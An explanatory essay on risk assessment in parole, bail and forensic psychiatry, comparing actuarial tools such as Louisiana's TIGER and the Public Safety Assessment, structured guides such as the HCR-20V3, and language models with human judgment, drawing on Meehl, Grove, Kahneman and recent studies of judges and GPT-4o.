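# Algorithmic consistency and human judgment in criminal and clinical risk assessment

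## How risk is assessed and what the assessments decide

Risk assessment in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry means estimating how likely a person is to offend or become violent, so that a court, prison, probation service or hospital can decide what to do. The estimate may come from a professional's opinion, a points table, a structured guide or software trained on past cases. A common argument is that automated methods should supply consistency and analytical power while people continue to exercise judgment, because only people can preserve the ethical integrity of the decision. Ethical integrity here means that the decision is specific to the individual, open to reasons and explained, and that someone is accountable for it.

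In Louisiana, a risk score can bar a prisoner from a parole hearing. *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (ProPublica, 2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who was nearly blind, used a wheelchair and was more than midway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had a clean disciplinary record and had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. The state's scoring system, TIGER, rated him a moderate risk of reoffending. Under a new law, prisoners with moderate or high ratings cannot plead their cases before the parole board, so he lost his parole hearing. ProPublica reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prison population, have such ratings, though not all of them are eligible for parole.

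A formula uses a few recorded facts from a file and leaves out the rest. According to ProPublica, TIGER covers factors that a prisoner cannot change and does not consider efforts at rehabilitation, so the classes and the treatment could not have changed the result.

A clinician with the same file would ask what led Alexander to offend, whether those conditions still hold, and what he would be going home to. The clinician would write up the answers as a formulation, which is an explanation of why a person offended and when they might do so again. For *Does Risk Formulation Help Independent Review Board Decisions on Release of Prisoners?* (2025), McMurran, Payne and colleagues interviewed 19 members of the Parole Board for England and Wales about formulations. One member gave the example of a man whose homelessness raises his risk only if he also mixes with antisocial peers and uses a particular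 drug. The usual kind of points table doesn't include such conditions. Another member rejected formulations, saying that hypotheses are not evidence and that he or she could not base a decision on them.

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, could read the whole file, including course certificates, and write a fluent assessment within minutes. Without fixed instructions, the facts it considers and the weight it gives them can vary, and a differently worded request may produce a different report. Researchers can also give an LLM the same checklist a clinician uses, as Farber did in a pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*.

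Which parts of a decision like Alexander's should a consistent method settle? Which parts should stay with the person who decides?

### Six decisions and what their errors cost

A risk assessment can lead to a person being treated as dangerous who would not have offended, which is a false positive, or to a person being treated as safe who does offend, which is a false negative. Both errors occur in every kind of decision that uses risk assessment, but a false positive harms the person assessed, while a false negative harms the victim of the offense.

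| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | The defendant waits in jail for a trial that may end in acquittal, and may lose work or housing | A new victim suffers an offence, or the defendant does not return to court |
| Sentence | The offender serves a longer term, or goes to prison instead of on probation; taxpayers fund it | The next victim bears a harm that a longer term would have prevented or delayed |
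| Prison security level | The prisoner lives under tighter control, often with less access to work and visits | Staff and other prisoners face assaults |
| Parole | The prisoner serves more years, and the family waits too | A member of the public is harmed, and the board takes the blame |
| Supervision | The person must meet more conditions, each one a new way to fail, and takes up an officer's time | Nobody notices a worsening case until there is a victim |
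| Discharge from a forensic hospital | The patient stays under needless restrictions, in a bed that someone else needs | The patient leaves without enough support, and others may suffer violence |

The last row is a simplification. Gunenc, Fitton and Beazley (2024), in *Use of the HCR-20 Version 3 with Women*, point out that a woman who leaves hospital too soon may herself suffer worsening mental health or even die. Refusing parole can also put the public at risk, since it usually only postpones release. In Louisiana, 40.3% of people who served their full sentences reoffended within five years, against 22.2% of those released on parole, according to state figures that ProPublica reported. The gap does not prove that parole prevents crime, because parole boards try to release people who are less likely to reoffend.

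Different decisions also require different forecasts, so an accurate score can be the wrong evidence for a particular decision. In *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, Slobogin (2026) argues that a forecast has to match the law on the outcome, the period and the alternatives to detention. Some US statutes require a risk of sexual violence or of substantial bodily harm, while many instruments predict any new crime, or count simple assaults as violence. Many instruments predict behavior over several years, but pretrial detention is usually far shorter. The law may also require a judgment about whether something milder than detention would be enough. A score built from static factors, such as past convictions, helps little with that judgment, while dynamic factors, such as drug use, at least identify something that treatment or supervision could change.

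### Four methods, and where discretion enters each

Every assessment involves choosing risk factors, scoring the person on each one, combining the scores into a rating and acting on it. The methods differ in which of these steps they leave to human judgment.

In **unstructured judgment**, the assessor, whether a psychiatrist or a judge, considers whatever seems to matter and reaches an overall opinion. This allows the assessor to consider any fact, however unusual, but it also means that two assessors may not be judging the same things. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* cites a study of one US jurisdiction where some judges released about 50% of defendants and others almost 90%. Differences in caseload could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

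**Actuarial instruments** settle the first three steps in advance. Designers choose the factors and the points for each, the assessor looks up the facts, and the score is the sum of the points. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) dates the use of algorithmic tools in US courts to the 1970s. Early tools relied on criminal history, and later ones added treatment needs.

Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research published its whole formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The formula uses nine factors: age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different subsets of these factors predict three outcomes: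 failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The points for the first two outcomes convert to scales from 1 to 6, and the points for the third convert to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

A 45-year-old man arrested for shoplifting might have one prior conviction, for a felony assault that sent him to prison twenty years ago, with no pending charge and no missed hearings. On the failure-to-appear scale, he gets 1 point for having a prior conviction, which converts to a score of 2. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 1 point for the felony, 1 for the violent conviction and 2 for the prison sentence, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 3. On the new-violent-arrest scale, he gets 2 points, below the 4 that trigger the flag. If he had missed two hearings in the past two years, his failure-to-appear score would rise from 2 to 5 and his new-arrest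 score from 3 to 4. The assault, however, would earn the same points if it had happened two years ago.

The PSA leaves room for discretion before and after scoring, but not during it. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, explains that each locality must first write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid assessors to calculate scores by hand and require them to report the three scores separately. The judge then weighs the scores along with other information and may depart from the matrix. Louisiana's parole law removes this discretion after scoring, at least for anyone above low risk.

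**Structured professional judgment (SPJ)** specifies which risk factors to consider but lets the assessor decide how to combine them. Scholars in Canada developed it in the late 1990s. They objected that actuarial tools depended on the samples used to develop them, left out relevant factors and gave little guidance on how to reduce risk, according to *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* (2022).

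The HCR-20V3, published in 2013, is the best-known example. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* lists its 20 factors:

- Ten historical factors cover past problems with violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, trauma, violent attitudes, and response to treatment or supervision.
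- Five clinical factors cover the last six months: insight, violent thoughts or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, and response to treatment or supervision.
- Five risk management factors look six months ahead, to professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, and stress and coping.

The assessor works through seven steps. After gathering information, the assessor rates each factor as present, partially present or absent, and judges how relevant it is to this person's violence. The assessor then writes a formulation, describes scenarios of possible violence, plans how to manage the risk, and gives a summary rating of low, moderate or high. The manual sets no cut-off points. For the shoplifter in the PSA example, an assessor would have to record the old assault but could decide that it bears little on how he lives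 now and rate him low, while another assessor could follow the same rules and disagree.

Practitioners sometimes add up scores on an SPJ guide and apply a cutoff, as they would with an actuarial instrument. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated* describes how the prison service in the Australian state of Victoria has clinicians score women from the file on the HCR-20's ten historical factors, and only those who score 8 or more out of 20 receive the full assessment. Much of the research on the HCR-20, the best-known SPJ guide, also tests it as if it were an actuarial instrument. A review, *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, found that 92% of 191 studies of the previous version relied on summed item scores, and that no study of version 3 examined the scenario or management steps.

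In **machine learning**, a computer program sets the weights by adjusting a model until it fits past cases with known outcomes. People still choose the data, the outcome to predict and usually the candidate factors. Atkinson and Casagrande contrast this with actuarial tools, whose weights analysts set by hand, but the distinction is hard to maintain. They count logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, as machine learning, and a points table may be just a simplified version of what someone learned from data. They also wrongly credit the PSA to the federal government. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* records that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions.

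LLMs differ more sharply from earlier tools. An LLM needs no fixed list of factors and no local set of labelled outcomes, and it can score a factor such as "insight" from a page of notes, which a points table cannot. Discretion enters through the wording of the instructions and through how the model weighs the facts, which nobody can observe directly. In that respect, an LLM without a checklist is more like unstructured judgment than like the PSA.

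### How to measure an assessment

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same case the same rating. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. Suppose two psychologists score three patients on the HCR-20V3, which has a maximum score of 40. If they give the first patient 10 and 12, the second 20 and 22, and the third 30 and 32, the ICC in its simplest form is 0.98, because nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the patients. If the pairs are instead 6 and 16, 16 and 26, and 26 and 36, each patient's average is unchanged but the ICC drops to 0.60. Most published ICCs for the HCR-20V3 are in the 0.70s and 0.80s, according to *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts*, though several of the studies were done by the tool's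 own developers or translators, and several took place in research conditions with nothing at stake. For the German version, *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* cites a median reliability of 0.65.

The AUC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen person who offends had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two people who offend had scores of 3 and 5, and two who did not had scores of 2 and 4. The offender has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. This does not mean that 75% of the forecasts were right. The HCR-20V3 had similar AUCs, from 0.70 to 0.77, among 100 Australian forensic patients.

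Calibration is the match between predicted and observed rates. If a tool gives 200 people a 30% risk of offending and 60 of them offend, it is well calibrated for that group; if only 30 offend, it has overstated their risk by a factor of two. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Doubling every predicted risk would not change the AUC, which depends only on ranking, but a judge who sees "60%" when the true risk is 30% may well detain someone they would otherwise release.

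The number of false positives and false negatives depends on where someone sets the cutoff for "high risk". Imagine 1,000 prisoners, 100 of whom would commit a violent offence if released. A tool labels 250 of them high risk, including 70 of the 100. That leaves 30 false negatives and 180 false positives, so 72% of those labelled high risk would not have committed a violent offence. With a higher cutoff, the tool might label only 100 prisoners high risk, including 40 of the future offenders, and make 60 errors of each kind. Statistics alone cannot determine which cutoff is better. If the board holds everyone above the cutoff, nobody learns which of them were false positives.

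Agreement between assessors does not make their ratings accurate. Suppose two assessors both rate prisoners A and B high risk and C and D low risk, and that C and D later offend while A and B do not. The ICC, which measures agreement, is 1, but the AUC, which measures how well the ratings predict offending, is 0. A US tool called the Static Risk Assessment had a similar problem. It gave people convicted of murder lower risk scores because the records showed fewer new arrests among them. Atkinson and Casagrande's explanation is that many murderers never leave prison and so cannot appear in later arrest records. Any two officers who entered the same facts would have got the same misleading score, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the problem.

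### The tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Courts and clinics still mostly rely on the older methods. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. *Implementing the PSA*, a list kept by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, adds many cities and counties, including Los Angeles and Cook County, and new ones joined in 2025 and 2026. Secure psychiatric services in England routinely complete the HCR-20V3, according to *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version*. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* calls the HCR-20 the most commonly used violence risk instrument in the world. One of the tool's authors wrote that page and has an interest in the claim, but a 2014 survey of professionals in 44 countries found the same.

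The US Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory lists 315 entries, 114 of them "high-impact", according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Only 188 of the 315 are active, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Several entries concern risk assessment. BRAVO predicts misconduct by newly admitted federal prisoners and assigns them a security level. The Federal Bureau of Prisons also uses AI to predict reoffending by current inmates and sex offenders, and a separate entry, PATTERN, predicts whether adult prisoners will reoffend. The inventory labels PATTERN "agentic AI", a term that usually means software that can carry out tasks by itself, but the label alone does not establish that an LLM or anything similar produces the score. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) warns of this confusion,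 in which agencies discuss and govern very different tools as if they were one technology.

Atkinson and Casagrande reviewed 56 studies of US criminal justice and found none reporting that courts use deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, to assess risk. COMPAS, a commercial tool at the centre of a long dispute over race, appeared in 37 of the studies and the PSA in 19, but these counts reflect scholarly attention more than use in courts. They included only peer-reviewed work and note that a tool is usually several years old before outsiders can examine it closely, so their review would not capture recent uses such as an officer pasting a case file into a chatbot this spring.

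## The case for letting a fixed rule decide

The argument for deciding by formula is almost a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, were favourable. Prison psychiatrists had also predicted who would succeed. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the study in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and the figures here come from the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When two of the psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists had also left some cases undecided,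 while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) reports that counting favourable facts, with a cutoff of ten, was 86% accurate at predicting success and 51% accurate at predicting failure. On those figures, a count that a clerk could have done was one percentage point ahead of the better psychiatrist at predicting success and level with the better one at predicting failure.

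Meehl asked which forecasts better from the same facts about a person, an expert who thinks them over or a formula that always combines them in the same way. He limited the question to forecasts with a short list of possible outcomes and left open-ended questions to clinicians. He called the expert's method "clinical", whatever the expert's profession.

### Why discretion would need a justification

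The case for rules begins with the principle that courts and hospitals should treat like cases alike. Two prisoners with the same record, conduct in prison and plans should get the same answer from a parole board, whoever is sitting that day.

People don't reliably judge the same case the same way. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call unwanted variation between such judgments "noise" and trace it to several causes. Some assessors are harsher than others overall, assessors differ in which kinds of case they treat harshly, and the same assessor can judge the same case differently on another occasion. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) similarly argued that fatigue, recent experience or the order of the facts can change an expert's conclusion, whereas a formula always gives the same result for the same data.

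An experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolates the effect of this inconsistency on accuracy. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings to copy how that clinician tended to weigh the test scores. When he checked the clinicians and the equations against the patients' actual diagnoses, every equation was more accurate than the clinician it copied. The equations contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the clinicians' own weights the same way every time. The effect is small, though it held up in 15 studies of various tasks.

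Under this view, experts are still needed to find and rate the facts. In one study from Meehl's book, skilled readers of social casework files rated specific factors from a first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted clients' later progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47. The same readers' own overall predictions from those interviews had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. Meehl compared the task to a supermarket checkout, where nobody wants the clerk to estimate the total by looking at the basket.

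A rule is also easier to question. Spivak and Shepherd (2021), in *Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk Assessment*, point out that anyone can rerun a formula to learn whether a person's classification would change if he were ten years older or had no criminal record. A clinician can answer the same question, but may be making up an explanation afterwards, since people have limited insight into how they reach a judgment. An agency can also test a formula on past cases and change one weight without retraining a whole staff. This part of the argument works for the PSA, whose formula is published, but much less well for a tool whose owner keeps the weights secret.

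If all of this is right, an assessor who wants to depart from the rule must give a reason to think that doing so improves the decision.

### The comparative studies

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' judgment, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He cautioned that little was known about the skill of some of the clinicians, and that some researchers had tested formulas on the same people they had used to set the weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. He also noted that nearly all the studies were limited to predicting success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis.

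Grove and Meehl later searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour, and found 136. They counted a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was about as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula won in 64 studies, the two were roughly even in 64, and the clinicians won in 8. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no subject or profession in common. More experience and longer training made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis published in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Recht also cites a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about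 even and 10% favoured clinicians.

A formula can use clinical impressions as well as hard facts. In 1941, Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, some of which required psychiatrists to make highly interpretive judgments about a patient's character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale predicted correctly for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Psychiatrists made judgments like these every day, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined them.

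*Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, a work of philosophy, draws on this record to propose a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling": given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and typically more reliably.

The evidence that formulas predict at least as reliably as people is stronger than the evidence that they predict more reliably, because almost half of the 136 studies Grove and Meehl reviewed were ties. They favor the formula in a tie because it costs less. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to prefer the formula if a conference or hearing exists only to produce a forecast. The studies cover football games, business failures and college grades as well as parole and violence,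 so they give reason to expect that formulas will do at least as well at predicting reoffending, but they don't settle it.

### The arithmetic of error

Consistency and accuracy are different things, and *Noise* connects them with an equation from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise

Bias is the average error, and noise is the variance of the estimates around their own average. The book measures noise as a standard deviation, so it squares noise as well as bias. Suppose a defendant's true risk of offending is 30%, and three assessors estimate it at 20%, 30% and 40%. Their average is correct, so their bias is zero and all of their error is noise. Their errors are −10, 0 and +10, so the mean squared error is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or 66.7.

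A rule that always gives this defendant 35% has no noise and a bias of 5, so its mean squared error is 25. That is lower than the assessors' 66.7, even though the rule's estimate is never right. A rule that always gives 45% has a bias of 15 and an error of 225, more than three times that of the assessors. A perfectly consistent rule is more accurate than the assessors only if its bias is below about 8.2, the square root of 66.7.

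The assessors may also share a bias. If they had said 30%, 40% and 50%, their error would be 100 for bias plus 66.7 for noise, or 166.7. A rule with the same bias would score 100. Removing noise always helps if nothing else changes, but replacing people with a rule also replaces their bias with the rule's. An agency can't know whether that is an improvement until it has checked the rule against outcomes. The Static Risk Assessment, for example, consistently gave misleadingly low scores to people convicted of murder.

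Averaging several assessors' estimates can also reduce noise, without a fixed rule. In the first example, the average of the three estimates is exactly 30%. More generally, the average of three independent estimates has a third of the noise of a single estimate. But this requires three assessors and doesn't reduce any bias they share.

Recht argues that rules win such contests almost by definition. Suppose 30% of a large group of people with identical recorded facts will offend, and each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 100 for someone who offends and 0 for someone who does not. Giving everyone a forecast of 30% produces an average error of 2,100, the lowest possible for any single number. Scattering the forecasts evenly at random across 20%, 30% and 40% raises the error to 2,166.7, and the increase equals the variance of the forecasts. An assessor can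 do better than a uniform 30% only by knowing something beyond the recorded facts that helps separate future offenders from the rest. Recht calls this a rigged game because choosing to judge forecasts by their average success determines which method is best.

The proof applies to the best possible rule for a given set of facts. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that nobody has that rule, joking that only an "Omniscient Jones" knows it. They argue that a statistician with enough past cases will come closer to it than a clinician. This is plausible when new cases resemble the past ones, but much less certain after a change in the law or in the people assessed.

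### Consistency as equal treatment

Supporters of rules argue that rules are more ethical as well as more accurate. Suppose a court detains anyone whose estimated risk is 40% or higher. The defendant whose true risk is 30% goes home if he draws either of the first two assessors, and goes to jail if he draws the third. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein liken this to a lottery, since nothing about him explains the difference. In the US jurisdiction where some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90%, at least part of the gap was probably luck of this kind. A rule removes that luck. It also lets each defendant find out in advance how the facts of his case will count, a protection that an accurate but moody judge can't offer.

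Equal treatment is only a partial defence of any particular rule. The rule that always gives 45% would wrongly jail every defendant whose true risk is 30%. A rule also treats people the same whenever their recorded facts match, even if an unrecorded fact sets them apart. Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a rule's errors at least form a pattern that someone can find and correct, while the errors of a hundred inconsistent judges are much harder to see.

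Grove and Meehl also make an ethical argument, that using the less accurate of two methods "is not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They reject the objection that formulas degrade people by treating them as objects. A doctor, in their view, can choose penicillin because trials support it and still be kind, while one who chooses a worse treatment because it feels more personal is using the patient for the doctor's own comfort. This argument fits medicine better than detention, because a patient gains from an accurate prognosis, while a prisoner correctly rated high risk may lose his freedom for other people's benefit. In criminal justice, the argument from equal treatment is more persuasive, because it holds even for the person the decision goes against.

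Another ethical objection is that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Grove and Meehl respond that no sensible patient who asked how often an operation succeeds would accept a doctor's reply that she is an individual, so percentages do not matter. They concede that it is hard to choose the group from which to take the percentage. When Meehl was 75, his estimated chance of dying within a year went up if an actuary considered his heart valve and down if the actuary considered his daily five-mile walk. Each estimate was correct for its group, and no formula determines which group to use.

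### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to rules. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep the 84% estimate. The injury decides the case, but it is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a good share of cases.

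Grove and Meehl reply that people see "broken legs," or exceptions to the formula, where there are none. Suppose a clinician and a formula both forecast 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes. They agree on 900 and are right in 630 of those. On the other 100 they disagree, so exactly one of them is right each time. If the clinician is right in 55 of the 100, she has 685 correct forecasts to the formula's 675. If she is right in only 40, she has 670 to its 690. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall, and they very rarely are. People tend to miss this because they remember catching the formula's mistakes but forget introducing their own.

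The inference is weaker than Grove and Meehl make it sound. In the 64 ties, the clinicians' disagreements may have been right about half the time. Many disagreements also arise because the clinician weighs ordinary facts inconsistently, not because she has noticed a broken leg. Suppose 20 of the 100 disagreements involve a rare and decisive fact, and the clinician is right in 15 of them. In the other 80, which come from inconsistency, she is right in 25. She is then right in only 40 of the 100, and the formula does better overall. A policy of overriding the formula only in the 20 special cases would get 700 of the 1,000 right, more than either the clinician or the formula. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this possibility, recommend a high threshold for overriding, and say they know of no study that tested it.

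They also explain why the original example is so convincing. Anyone can verify a hip cast, and everyone knows that it keeps a person at home. Most reasons for overriding a risk score are harder to verify or less certain in their effect. Calvin Alexander's near-blindness and wheelchair are as easy to verify as a cast, and they would count heavily against a forecast of street violence. But he was in prison for drug offences, and it is much less obvious that his disabilities would prevent those. His completed courses are easy to verify too, but how far they lower his risk is an empirical question. If they do lower it, a supporter of rules would want the formula to include them, so that every prisoner who takes the courses gets the credit.

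### What would refute the view

Grove and Meehl say their conclusion holds "until further notice", and their replies to critics indicate what evidence would overturn it. A critic would have to name a kind of forecast in advance and show, in repeated studies, that experts beat a properly built formula when both have the same facts. The same experts would have to beat it again on new cases, since with enough clinicians someone will do so by luck. Stories about a brilliant diagnosis would not count, and neither would a promise that clinicians could improve with feedback. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they still did not come close to matching a simple formula with four equally weighted variables.

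The case for a fixed rule could also fail in a particular prison system. If the formula's estimates there were wrong by enough to outweigh the noise it removed, the argument would favour correcting the formula, or returning to human judgment until it was corrected. Evidence could similarly justify allowing more overrides. Assessors would record the decisive fact before the outcome was known, and an auditor would later count how often they had been right. In parole and bail, that count would be one-sided, because nobody finds out whether a person detained despite a low score would have offended.

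Some objections to using a formula do not concern its accuracy. A prisoner might accept that the formula forecasts better than any parole board and still insist that someone hear him before refusing his release. Meehl's argument and comparisons of hit rates do not address this objection, because they concern only how well each method forecasts.

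## The case for human judgment

A prisoner who insists on a hearing might be making any of at least five separate demands, all of which the phrase "ethical integrity" covers:

- The decider should judge him as an individual, not as a member of a group.
- The decider should be open to reasons that nobody gave the model, such as remorse, a changed life or a plea for mercy.
- Someone should explain the decision and answer for it.
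- Another person should judge him, because that is a form of respect.
- The professionals involved should meet their own duties of care and honesty, which they cannot hand to a machine.

Some of these demands would no longer apply if machines became good enough, but others still would. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, separates objections to a machine's output from objections to its procedure. He writes about appeal judges, but the distinction applies equally to parole boards. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas argues against, would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as a human judge's did, because he thinks only the result matters. Tasioulas replies that people also care how someone reaches a decision. For example, a person has reason to choose her own spouse, even if a parent or a government data analyst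 would choose better.

The example of choosing a spouse shows that how a decision is made can matter. It doesn't show that a prisoner should want a human to decide his case, because a person choosing a spouse is deciding about her own life, and a prisoner does not decide his own parole.

### Judging the individual

The first claim is that the state should act against someone because of his own conduct, not because of traits he shares with others. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) connects this with Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, though he doubts that it justifies a general right to a human decider. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing, could object on this ground to the TIGER score, which did not factor in his conduct in prison.

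But a clinician's experience is also knowledge of other people. Suppose a psychiatrist has followed up 40 men much like her current patient, and 10 of them became violent. If she puts his risk at 25%, she is relying on a group, as a formula does, but a smaller one. With 40 cases, chance alone could make her figure 13 percentage points too high or too low. With 4,000 cases, the margin would be about 1.3 points.

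She may, however, know facts about him that the formula leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, write the difference as two functions:

machine forecast = f(X)

human forecast = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. U stands for facts that a judge can see and the tool cannot, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo. The term ε is noise from sources such as fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. Access to U improves the human forecast only if it adds more accuracy than the noise removes. Facts can also move from U to X, as when an agency starts recording tattoos. An LLM that reads the whole file has far more in X than a points table does.

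The psychiatrist can also use the man's own past as evidence. The Parole Board member's example was a man whose homelessness raises his risk only under certain conditions. The psychiatrist could reach that conclusion by comparing the periods of homelessness when he offended with those when he did not. This would tell her about him in particular, which a table of other men's outcomes does not. But this evidence is often thin, since he may have been homeless only three or four times, and she still needs general knowledge of people to guess which differences between those periods mattered. An LLM with the same file could attempt the same comparison, so this is a good objection to a short, fixed list of factors but a weaker one to machines in general.

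Individual evidence has a special role in deciding whether someone did something. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen was not blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something went wrong with the friend's eyesight. Only the friend's belief depended on the actual colour. Huq argues that only evidence like hers can support deterrence, because people have no reason to obey the law if the penalty does not depend on what they do.

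Direct observation matters much less for forecasts, because a psychiatrist cannot observe an offence that has not happened. Huq asks why group evidence should be good enough for seatbelt laws but not for bail and parole. One answer is that a seatbelt law slightly inconveniences everyone, while detention places a very heavy burden on one person. That is a reason to require stronger evidence before detaining anyone, but human forecasts would have to meet the same standard.

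### Remorse, change and mercy

A rule can produce an injustice that its drafters did not foresee, and the legal tradition of equity lets a judge depart from the rule to avoid it. Tasioulas reads Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein as treating such discretion as inherently noisy. He replies that it is noisy only if there are no good reasons to depart from the rule, or if judges fail to act on those reasons reliably. Some people think judges should not have this power at all. Kant called equity "a mute divinity" and considered mercy toward offenders unjust in almost every case.

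The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgment from reckoning, the calculation at which machines excel. Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, summarises his view in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026). Judgment requires people to deliberate about how ethical ideals apply in particular conditions and to grapple with other people's views of what is at stake. She argues that a machine can measure how much uncertainty there is, but jurors have to consider what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. An LLM can write a competent paragraph on that question, so the distinction cannot rest for long on differences in the text produced. Chakravarti's more durable point is that jurors take responsibility for the punishment that follows.

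Remorse may be evidence that a person is less likely to reoffend. If so, assessors could rate it, and a formula could include the rating. But while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count expressions of remorse among the useful facts that only a judge sees, they count demeanour among the misleading ones, and at a hearing a judge reads remorse largely from demeanour. Remorse may also be a reason for leniency whatever the person's risk, so even a perfect forecast would not settle whether to shorten a deserved sentence.

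Huq objects that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, and the hope of receiving it cannot support a right to a human decision. But a person can have a right to ask for something without a right to get it, as a convict does when petitioning for a pardon.

Huq's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that new reasons matter only if the law allows them to count. A driver can argue little about a speed limit of 50 miles per hour but a great deal about an order to "drive reasonably." Louisiana's parole law resembles the speed limit. The score leaves out Alexander's courses and makes him ineligible for a hearing, and an official who applied the law faithfully would also have to ignore the courses and refuse him a hearing. His complaint is about the statute, and having a human apply it would not help him.

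### When judges and language models decide the same case

Two experiments have compared judges with LLMs on cases that contained sympathetic facts. In the first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The four versions of the case materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

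Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran reworded GPT-4o's instructions to make it act more like a human judge, with little or no success.

If each judge decided one version, only about eight judges decided each version, so the size of the effect on them is quite uncertain. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), an account of a lecture by Posner, describes sympathy as influencing the judges "at the margins".

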